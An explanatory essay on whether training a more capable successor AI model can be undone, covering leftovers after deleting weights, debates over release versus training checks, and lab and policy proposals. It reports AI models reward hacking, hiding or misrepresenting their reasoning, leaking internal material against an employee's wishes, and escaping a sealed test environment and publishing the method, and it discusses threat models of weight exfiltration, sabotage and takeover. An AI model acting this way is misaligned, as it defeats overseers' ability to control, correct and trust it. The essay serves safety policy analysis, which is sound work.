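# Whether training a more capable successor model is a reversible decision

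## What a training run produces and what deletion removes

A successor model is an AI model that a developer trains to be more capable than the best one it already has. The trained model is stored as a set of computer files. If the company dislikes what it finds and deletes every copy, nobody can run the model, and to that extent the company is back where it started. But by the time anyone has seen enough of a model to dislike it, the training run has usually produced a good deal besides those files. Some of this may be outside the company, and deleting the files doesn't remove it.

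Whether training a successor is reversible matters because some plans for sharing safety work between people and AI systems would let an AI make a decision alone only if people can reverse it afterwards. Under such a plan, an AI could decide when to build a more capable AI if that training counts as reversible, and otherwise people would still decide.

### From pretraining to release

A language model is a network of simple processing units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the others. Training adjusts these numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

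Pretraining, which produces the base model, comes first and usually takes longest. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and the weights change until the network has learned the patterns in them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During training, the staff save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. They do this partly so that they can perform a rollback, which means returning to an earlier checkpoint and discarding what came later, if training crashes or the model's behaviour gets worse.

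Post-training then makes the base model usable. Developers train it further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the outputs they want. The leading companies publish little about their models, so a sense of the time and cost involved has to come from a fairly small one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a timetable for a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data and code along with its models. The run took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, with about 47 days for pretraining (including two short follow-up stages) and 9 for post-training. At market rates for the chips, it would cost $2.75 million.

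On those figures, a developer that erased the finished model but kept the base model would lose nine days' work out of 56. The share is probably larger at the leading companies, since recent gains have come increasingly from post-training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Still, a deletion removes much more if it includes the base model.

A promising version of the model next goes into internal use, where the company's staff write code and do research with it. Release to outsiders comes later, if at all. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, followed this path in early 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026). Anthropic held back the first deployable version for 24 hours while a team checked whether it might damage the company's own systems. It opened an early version to internal use on 24 February. By 7 April, six weeks later, it had offered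 access to a limited set of partner organisations and had decided against general release.

Staff saw the most worrying behaviour only in the weeks of monitored internal use that followed those 24 hours. So in this case, at least, the model had already done a fair amount of work before the company could have objected to what it found.

If outsiders use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off. But once the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, and deleting the original has almost no effect.

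### What stays when the weights go

The Allen Institute publishes so much that its releases are about the best inventory available of what a training run produces. Ettinger and colleagues list intermediate checkpoints, the final models and data for each stage, the code for training and data preparation, the evaluation tools and the logs. A commercial developer presumably has most of the same things, plus whatever outputs the model has generated since deployment.

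| What the run leaves | Does erasing the final weights remove it? | What removal would take |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes, on the machines where the developer erases them | Nothing more |
| Checkpoints, including the base model | No, each is a separate file | Erasing every one from which staff could carry on |
| Backups and working copies | No | Finding them all |
| Smaller models trained on its outputs | No, they have their own weights | Erasing them or training them again without those outputs |
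| Data the model generated | No | Tracing it, and dealing with any model that has since learned from it |
| Code the model wrote | No | Reviewing and replacing it |
| The training recipe | No | Erasing code, settings and data mix, which staff may remember anyway |
| Test results | No | Erasing reports and logs, which few developers would want to do |
| Staff knowledge | No | No procedure exists |

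A training run can produce many checkpoints. *OLMo* (2024) describes the release of more than 500 intermediate checkpoints, one every thousand steps of training. The Allen Institute saved them for other researchers, and a company without that aim might keep far fewer, but it will keep some. The versions a company keeps can differ in their safeguards. During the training of Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic also had a "helpful only" version, which has no safeguards. If a company deleted the finished model but kept a version like that, it would have kept the more dangerous of the two.

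Smaller models can carry much of the deleted model's ability. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from the best models of the day. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier. But a few thousand answers saved before the teacher was deleted are enough to pass on part of its ability without its weights.

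Generated data works the same way at a larger scale, and it can pass on traits as well as skills. Mythos Preview learned partly from synthetic data written by other models, and deleting those models now would not remove what it learned. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) mentions that Mythos Preview is also used heavily inside the company, including for coding and data generation. The resulting code and data are stored in the company's repositories, so deleting the model's weights would not delete them.

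A fault can persist in this way even after its source is cleaned up, as an experiment by Roesner and Kohno shows. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which used an AI agent that rewrites both its own improvement procedure and the instructions of a second agent, which does the actual tasks. Some of the practice tasks used self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority vouches for, and the first agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean set of tasks. They inherited an instruction rather than weights, so the experiment doesn't directly test the effect of deleting a model.

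The recipe and the knowledge behind it are even harder to delete. From a successful run, staff learn that a particular mix of data and settings produces a model of a particular strength. They would still know this if they erased the code and logs. Mostly they will not want to erase them, often for good reasons. Anthropic decided to hold back Mythos Preview but planned to use its findings on the model in releasing later models and designing their safeguards, as one would hope of a careful developer.

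A company can truthfully say "we deleted the model" while keeping the previous day's checkpoint, a student model and a large store of generated text. For others to rely on that claim, it has to specify which checkpoints, copies, student models and datasets the company deleted and which it chose to keep. The same question of scope arises when courts and regulators order a company to delete a model. The claim also depends on earlier records, because a company can erase a derived dataset only if somebody noted where it came from.

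### Three senses of "reversible"

People who call training reversible may mean that the developer can destroy the file, that the developer can return to its earlier policy of working with the old model and leaving the stronger one untrained, or that the world can return to its state before the run. These meanings are easy to confuse, and destroying the file guarantees neither of the other two.

Take a company that erases its new weights in March and keeps the recipe. In April the managers change their minds and order the run again. It is a safer bet now, because the staff know that the recipe works. The file really had gone, but the policy had only paused. (The policy can also go back without the file: a company might lock the new weights away, use the old model for everything and train nothing stronger.)

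A company can erase the weights and return to its earlier policy by sincerely giving up on the stronger model, but it cannot recover the computing time or make an outside tester forget what the model could do. If the model published something on the internet during its weeks of internal use, the company may get the page taken down, but it cannot recall copies that other people have made.

The harm and cost that remain after a model is deleted can be called residual loss. It is zero if the decision to train was fully reversible. It excludes benefits that remain, such as a test result that warns a developer off a bad method or a fix for a bug the model found. This makes residual loss a better measure than a count of everything left over, but a harder one to apply, because someone has to judge what each leftover will do. Anyone writing a rule that lets AI systems make reversible decisions therefore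 has to specify which sense of "reversible" they mean. It is easiest to establish whether a company can destroy the model's files, but this shows very little about residual loss.

### The rollback of Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded part of a training run, three days of reinforcement learning for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published that August, reports that staff had seen signs of reward hacking, which is when a model finds ways to earn its training rewards without doing the task. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It had picked up the habit in training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) whose instructions did mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward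 meant for honesty.

Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits and resumed training from there. Loading the checkpoint restored the weights exactly as they had been.

Going back to the checkpoint would not have been enough, because the fault lay in the environments. The same model practising on the same tasks would quite likely have learned the same tricks again, so Anthropic changed the environments as well. The company kept training the same model towards the same goal rather than returning to an earlier policy, and it used the rollback to do that training better.

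Reward hacking in general did not go away either. Anthropic reports that the finished model cheated only slightly less often than its predecessors on coding problems with no honest solution.

Deleting a version does not undo what it has already done. The rollback could not recover the three days of computing time spent on a very large cluster. Anthropic dates the rollback only to February, so it is unclear whether it came before or after internal use began on the 24th. The timing matters because other early versions of Mythos Preview did things that restoring a checkpoint cannot undo. One put internal technical material on a public code-sharing page against the wishes of the employee it was working for. Another, told to try to break out of a sealed test computer, succeeded and then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. Anthropic does not connect either incident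 with the discarded three days, but if the version from those days had done something similar, the rollback would not have undone it.

A second fault in the same model had a different outcome. The model writes out its reasoning, or "chain of thought", before it answers. Anthropic tries to keep that reasoning from affecting the reward, because rewarding it could teach the model to hide what it is doing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this separation failed in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, and that this was at least the second such accident. Anthropic says the problem also affected other recent models. It says it responded by freezing changes to its training environments for roughly a month, in April, while engineers rebuilt the software around them. This protects later runs but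 does not repair weights that the fault had already shaped, and Anthropic gave its partners the version of Mythos Preview that had been trained on the faulty episodes.

Anthropic could in principle have rolled back for this as well. But if the affected episodes were spread through the run, the last clean checkpoint would have been close to the start of reinforcement learning, and returning to it would have discarded most of that stage. Rolling back to remove the reviewer habit set the run back only three days because staff noticed the habit that soon after the model learned it.

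## Two views of which step cannot be undone

Most people who worry about advanced AI think that a developer makes at least one irreversible decision between planning a model and offering it to the public, but they disagree about which one. On the release view, the developer can change its mind until it releases the model. On the training view, that is too late, because a sufficiently capable model is dangerous as soon as its weights exist. The disagreement affects whether a safety rule should put its strictest check before training or before release, which can be months apart.

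### The release view

Few people defend the release view at length, perhaps because so much existing policy assumes it. The argument below is a reconstruction, though people who hold the view have stated most of its parts.

1. Until a developer releases a model, every copy of the weights sits on machines that the developer controls, so it can withhold the model or erase it.
2. Once the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them.
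3. Researchers can study many of a model's dangers, and many defences against them, only on a model that exists.
4. So a developer that trains a model, tests it and then decides about release learns something valuable and commits itself to nothing permanent.
5. The strictest check therefore belongs just before release.

The second premise has the most support. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, "come with no undo button". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a website that hosts a model can take it down, which deters casual users, but a determined person can still get it from anyone who stored or reposted a copy. The developer also cannot reliably repair the model after publishing it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a fault for everybody at once, but a company that has published the weights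 depends on other people to install the new version.

People who favour open models also accept that release cannot be undone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as one-directional. It was written for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that has released its own open models. A developer that keeps its weights private this year can still publish them next year, so if in doubt, it loses little by waiting.

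Drug regulation grew out of a similar thought. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of AI models, describes the American case behind it. In 1937 a company shipped 633 crates of a new liquid medicine that turned out to contain a poison used as antifreeze. Officials tracked down the remaining 234 gallons, but by then more than 100 people had died, and Congress began to require evidence of safety before a company could sell a new drug. On the release view, an AI model is much like that medicine and should be tested before release because it does its damage afterward. Published weights are harder to deal with than bottles because officials have no way to count the copies.

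OpenAI ran the kind of test that the third premise refers to on gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. It retrained versions of the models for harmful purposes and reported that even these did not reach the level of ability it counts as high. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing for this kind of worst-case misuse before a developer releases a model. Such a test requires a trained model, and OpenAI could still have withheld the weights if it had disliked the result.

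An economist would call the arrangement an option, because the developer pays for the training run and gets the right to decide later, with better information. But the developer's loss is limited to what it paid only if it can let the option lapse. The fourth premise therefore depends heavily on the first, that the developer holds every copy. Advocates of the release view have offered much less evidence for this than for the impossibility of recalling published weights.

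Read strictly, the view also implies that a company that only sells access through its own servers never takes an irreversible step. That seems too generous, since customers keep the answers they have saved, and any harm they have done with the model cannot be undone.

Safety policies have still mostly followed this reasoning. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both concentrated on tests before public deployment, according to METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). So did earlier work by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Companies also point to release decisions as proof of caution. An OpenAI executive told British MPs that scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was evidence that the company takes safety seriously, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs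 told*.

The framework by Tse and colleagues applies this view when setting its thresholds. It has "red lines" for outcomes that developers must not allow and "yellow lines" that give early warning. A developer can tolerate a somewhat more capable model if the weights will stay private, because restricted access and built-in safeguards reduce the risk. If it plans to publish the weights, it has to act on test results at a lower level of capability.

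The same framework leaves out loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes this danger worse. That limit is sensible for a document about open models, but it means the release view is most persuasive about misuse by outsiders and much less useful for judging a model that misbehaves while still inside the company.

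### The training view

The training view also combines the positions of people who want different things, from tighter security to a worldwide cap. Their combined argument is roughly as follows.

1. A capable model can cause serious harm before anyone releases it. Outsiders can steal it, staff can misuse it, and it may act against its developer's wishes.
2. The danger begins when the capable weights exist, which may be before training has finished.
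3. Nobody can reliably predict how capable a model will be, and tests on the finished model can miss things.
4. Nobody can count on the developer to delete the model before the harm is done.
5. The strictest check therefore belongs before the run.

METR made the case for the first two premises in January 2025. Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys come before sale because these products mainly endanger customers. METR thinks powerful AI is more like dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which can put the public at risk while still in the laboratory. A thief who copies the weights can use the model without the developer's restrictions, and testing before release does little to prevent this. Employees can misuse the model for their own ends. A model used inside the company could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside machines, or try to persuade or coerce people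 into helping it. METR adds that some of this could happen during training.

In a footnote, METR calls training "much less reversible" than internal use or public deployment. A company can stop the risks from public or internal use of a model by ending that use. If it stops training, however, it still has the weights, which a thief can take unless security is strong.

Here METR compares training with release through the developer's servers, not with publication of the weights, so METR and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* can both be right. The comparison also leaves out deletion. Theft remains a risk if a company merely stops working on a model, but erasing every copy removes that risk unless someone has already stolen the model. The training view therefore needs its fourth premise, which METR's essay does little to support.

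METR wanted developers to forecast what their next models could do, avoid building models that their safeguards couldn't handle, and secure their existing weights before making stronger models, but it did not ask anyone to stop. It argued that, at a minimum, developers should test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely.

### From permission to prohibition

*Certified Safe* goes further and gives a regulator the power to refuse a training run. The scheme borrows from how the American aviation authority certifies new aircraft. It would cover any model that takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, a threshold that no model had reached when the proposal came out. Before the run, the company would apply for a Training Authorization, describing the model's design and data, the timetable, the safety measures and the security of the data centres, and forecasting the model's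 performance at a series of checkpoints.

Inspectors would compare the forecasts with the actual results during the run. If the model did better than expected, the company would have to revise its forecasts and perhaps tighten security. If it did much better, for instance by matching the best existing models after a third of its training, the regulator could halt the run.

*Certified Safe* proposes requiring approval before training, in large part because a model can be stolen before anyone has used it. After training, the company would still have to show by experiments on the finished model that it was safe to deploy. The paper allows that a first version of the law might require only this later check, with approval before training added once models became more likely targets for theft. On this view, whether training needs permission depends on how attractive the resulting model is to thieves,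 which changes over time.

A much stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Governments would enforce this by locating specialised chips and banning anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 high-end ones outside monitored sites. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a cap, with a moratorium that drew on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons.

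The MIRI ceiling is a hundredth of the level at which *Certified Safe* would start to require permission, and developers had already passed it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and the larger gpt-oss model about 5 × 10²⁴. The draft would let people go on using existing models. (With these two it could hardly do otherwise, because both developers have published the weights.)

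Scher and colleagues write that "we need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained", rather than have governments wait until the danger is clearer. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so a limit near the expected danger might come too late. And once a system exists that could do catastrophic harm simply by running, governments would have to police its use as well as the training of new systems, which takes much more intrusive monitoring.

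Scher and colleagues are especially worried about systems that can do AI research. Such a system could find more efficient training methods, which would make a cap on computing power less effective at limiting AI capabilities. Researchers are already finding such methods. On the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, which is below the level at which training would be monitored. The draft therefore restricts some research as well as training.

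This argument depends less than METR's on a thief or a careless company. If a new model discovered a better way to train models, the discovery would remain even if the developer erased the model the next day. But the argument applies only to systems that can do a good deal of research themselves, so it is a weaker reason to forbid a training run that would produce a modest improvement.

In the worst case that Scher and colleagues describe, a superintelligent system permanently takes power from humanity, and no one can delete anything. Their argument doesn't require this to be likely, because they regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable. They openly acknowledge in the draft that the world would forgo useful AI and the United States would give up its lead. A reader who thinks the chance of extinction is far smaller will find these sacrifices harder to justify.

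Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

### The argument inside the companies

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November, describes debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, based on accounts from more than two dozen unnamed people who knew of them. These people said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had made public, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some proposed keeping future models of this kind for internal use, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

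The unnamed sources mainly worried about control. One researcher feared that models smarter than their makers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully" and that many current safety methods would then fail. Sources also described reward hacking, and advanced models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it.

Readers cannot check what unnamed people told a reporter, and Mills writes of "some" and "others" without counting them. The report is decent evidence that people close to the work hold the training view, but weak evidence of how many do. Their worry still bears on reversibility. A company deletes a model because somebody has found something wrong with it, and if the model can fool its testers, they may never find a reason to delete it.

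The companies were more guarded on the record. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security.

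Anthropic, whose business is training such models, publicly accepts the first premise of the training view. It also said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. It did not endorse the demand from some of the unnamed insiders that training stop, and its statement is compatible with continuing to train under better protection.

### Whether the test can come first

If the strictest check comes before training, inspectors must rely on a forecast because there is no model to inspect yet. Developers can forecast a model's average error fairly well using "scaling laws", formulas fitted to earlier runs that relate this error to computing power and data. But particular skills can appear abruptly, and *Certified Safe* concedes that its methods may not foresee them. A regulator who relied on forecasts would presumably permit some dangerous models and forbid some harmless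 ones. Nobody would discover that the forbidden models were harmless, because they would never be trained.

Advocates of the release view can make the same point about defences. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their cap when, among other conditions, researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Under the cap, researchers would have to do this with existing models and fairly small new ones. But Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in far more advanced systems, so it is unclear how success on the small models could show that those problems had been solved.

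Supporters of the cap would answer that if the hardest problems appear at a level of capability where people could not recover from a failure, then training a model to study those problems takes the risk that the cap is meant to prevent. They give a similar reply to people who hope that AI will do the alignment research, arguing that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problems quickly and that building better ones adds to the danger.

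For less extreme models, advocates of the training view object on more practical grounds that pre-release tests come after exposure has begun. By the time staff have the results, the weights may have been on the company's servers for weeks and employees may have put the model to work, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview.

METR regards tests before deployment as probably necessary but wants testing to begin sooner, and *Certified Safe* proposes that companies test checkpoints throughout the training run. Earlier testing would shorten the exposure to theft but could not remove it, because a checkpoint capable enough to fail the test is also worth stealing.

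Both camps also rely on assessments that may be unreliable. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, examine the assumptions behind tests of AI models, such as that the testers have thought of all the serious ways a model could do harm, that the test tasks are a good stand-in for real ones, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. They argue that developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions. This weakens the case for training a model, testing it and then deciding what to do, because the test results may be wrong. But Barnett and Thiergart also criticise forecasts of future models, so a check before training would have a similar problem. Barnett later helped to write the MIRI draft, which deals with the uncertainty by setting the limit low.

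Some defences have to be applied before the model is trained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which removing harmful material from the training data worked ten times better against malicious retraining than defences added after training. A developer that first considers misuse when the model is finished can't use this defence without training again from scratch. Researchers presumably had to train models to discover this, but not the most capable model in the world.

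The main weakness in the claim that tests need a model seems to be that the model often doesn't have to be the successor. Somebody has to train models in order to learn about them, but for many purposes a model no stronger than today's best is enough. The successor itself is needed only for questions about abilities that no other model would have, and for those questions a forecast is a poor substitute for a test.

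The complaint about exposure counts against reversibility only if something happens during those few weeks that deletion does not undo. Exposure to thieves is a risk, but that risk ends if nothing is stolen and the company then erases everything.

### Four questions of fact

The two camps agree on a good deal. Both can accept that nobody can recall published weights, and METR wants tests before release as well as earlier ones. They disagree about how much loss would remain if a developer trained a model, kept it private and then deleted it. An advocate of the release view needs a reassuring answer to all four of the questions below to show that the decision was fully reversible. One bad answer would refute that claim, but it wouldn't be enough to justify a cap on training. Advocates of a cap also have to show that the loss would be large, and likely enough to outweigh what people would give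 up by leaving the model untrained.

1. Can a copy of the weights leave the company before the company deletes the model? The release view assumes that the developer can keep hold of every copy, while METR and *Certified Safe* both treat theft as a serious danger from the moment the weights exist.
2. What do rivals learn from the model's existence, and what do they do about it? If they speed up their own work once they know that a capability is achievable, they may not slow down again because the first developer has erased its files.
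3. Would the developer really delete the model? Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a power to delete is worth little if nobody is willing to use it.
4. What does the model do inside the company before deletion? It may write code, help to train other models or act against outsiders, as unreleased models did in the attack on Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, in July 2026.

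## The view that training can be made reversible enough

Some people accept that deleting a model doesn't undo everything but think a developer may still train one. On their view, reversibility is a matter of degree, so the developer should weigh the loss that would remain after deletion against the model's value. It can also reduce that loss before training starts, for instance by securing its servers or arranging to record everything the model produces. Like supporters of the training view, they want early safeguards, but once those are in place they would let the developer train the model and see what it can do.

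Anthropic and OpenAI both act on something like the view that training can be made reversible enough, although they mostly describe their measures as safety or security work and say little about undoing a training run.

### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a prospectus for potential shareholders that it had delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month to improve its defences against theft of the weights, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if the safeguards weren't good enough by then, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This may well be the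 delay disclosed in the prospectus. Amodei said that no security incident had caused it, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

The timing makes sense if theft is the main worry, because security has to be working before there is anything to steal. Anthropic also began requiring computing clusters with tightly restricted access for its most sensitive models. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. These measures should make theft less likely, though they would not make a stolen copy easier to recover.

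As a second measure, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in its own research to make later models more capable. During the wait, it may use the model for safety and security research if staff have judged it safe for internal use. If they find a serious fault in that time, the model will not yet have helped to build its successor, so they will have fewer effects to trace.

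Fourteen days is much longer than the 24 hours for which Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview. But staff noticed that model's most worrying behaviour over several weeks of internal use, so 14 days could still be too short. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI's main safeguard comes later in training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, a term from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic, which sketched some safety cases in 2024, used the UK AI Safety Institute's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Anthropic thought such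 an argument should ideally put an upper limit on the probability that training or deploying the system causes a catastrophe.

OpenAI doesn't claim to have reached that standard. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody planned.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes the stages of the procedure. After the team writes its safety case, a colleague looks for holes in it and writes a dissent, to which the team must respond. Senior managers then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company also needs a plan for pausing every affected run if somebody later finds a problem that might invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw.

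IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports a guideline that staff should be able to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models' answers, so that they can remove its effects if necessary. A developer with records of these uses could deal with several of the effects that remain after the model's weights are deleted.

By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it moved to outside customers. It had also disconnected its frontier training clusters from the internet, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains. Staff can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This limits what a misbehaving model can go on to do, but it doesn't reverse the model's earlier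 actions.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. By then, pretraining has already produced a base model, which a thief could take and post-train without following OpenAI's rules. Anthropic's delay is therefore better timed to protect against theft.

### Common limits on the next model

A company that waits while its rivals continue may lose business without making the world much safer. Partly for this reason, senior people at both companies have proposed conditions that every leading developer would have to meet.

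Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made his proposal in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To calculate it, researchers run the model on text kept out of its training and record the probability it gave to each actual next token. The log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.99 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 to choosing among about 2.1.

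Those two scores come from real models. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A recent model that scored about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further large changes in capability at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, and writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

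Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit they will not pass until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. After meeting the milestone, developers would set another limit further on. A limit based on perplexity could apply months before OpenAI's safety cases do, because a base model has a perplexity score as soon as pretraining produces it.

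Pachocki concedes four difficulties with perplexity. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it doesn't measure gains made outside pretraining. Nobody knows how low it can go, so near the floor a tiny improvement might represent a large gain in ability.

The gains outside pretraining look like the most serious of these. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Its models became far more capable over that time, mostly through post-training. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed all of those gains, which is presumably why Pachocki wants to combine it with other measurements.

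He also didn't name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he didn't specify who would verify that a developer had met the milestone. Until somebody settles these points, a developer can't tell from the proposal whether it may start a particular run.

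Amodei would use the law. His first essay on the subject, "We Must Pace the Frontier", came out on 12 September 2026 and called on the industry to slow down deliberately until safety research could catch up, according to Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. The second part, on 30 November, set out five principles for legislation:

- Developers would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it.
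- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to that of employees.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- Safeguards would have to keep up with capability, and the authorities could stop training or deployment if they fell behind.

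Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Amodei calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states would develop it first, and his belief that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has drafted a bill with Senator Sanders, replied that slowing down is not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

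### When waiting is worth its cost

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed a choice of this kind, whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in its natural state. Claude Henry published a closely related analysis the same year. If people expect to learn more later and cannot restore the land, comparing the average benefits of development with its average costs makes development look better than it is. Leaving the land alone keeps both choices open, which is worth something even to a person who doesn't mind taking risks.

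The argument for waiting holds only if waiting brings information and training can't be fully undone. If a developer could erase a model and all its consequences without losing anything, it would do better to train at once, look at the result and erase it if necessary. If it would know no more in six months than it knows today, it would have no reason to wait for information.

OpenAI has waited in roughly this way. In August 2026 it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to check how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI could learn something about the large run from the small ones before committing to it. Anthropic's delay works differently, at least for theft. Better security reduces the loss if the company's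 next model is dangerous, but it doesn't help the company find out whether the model is dangerous.

### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and the units are arbitrary.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to train a new model now or wait. There is a chance q = 0.2 that the model will prove unacceptable, in which case the developer deletes it and suffers a residual loss R. Otherwise the model is worth G = 100 if the developer trains it now, or 90 if the developer waits.

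Training now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × R on average, or 80 − 0.2R.

If waiting reveals whether the model would be acceptable, the developer trains only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72. Training now is better only if the expected gain from speed, 0.8 × 10 = 8, exceeds the expected loss from a bad model, 0.2 × R, which means R must be below 40.

Now suppose the developer can learn the answer only by training the model. Waiting gains it nothing, so it must choose between training now and never training, which is worth zero. Training is the better choice as long as 80 exceeds 0.2R, which means R must be below 400. That limit is ten times higher than before, even though the model and its dangers are the same, because the developer has no easier way to learn the answer.

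Most real cases probably lie in between. If waiting has a 50% chance of revealing the answer, and the developer trains after the delay even if it doesn't, the limit is 80.

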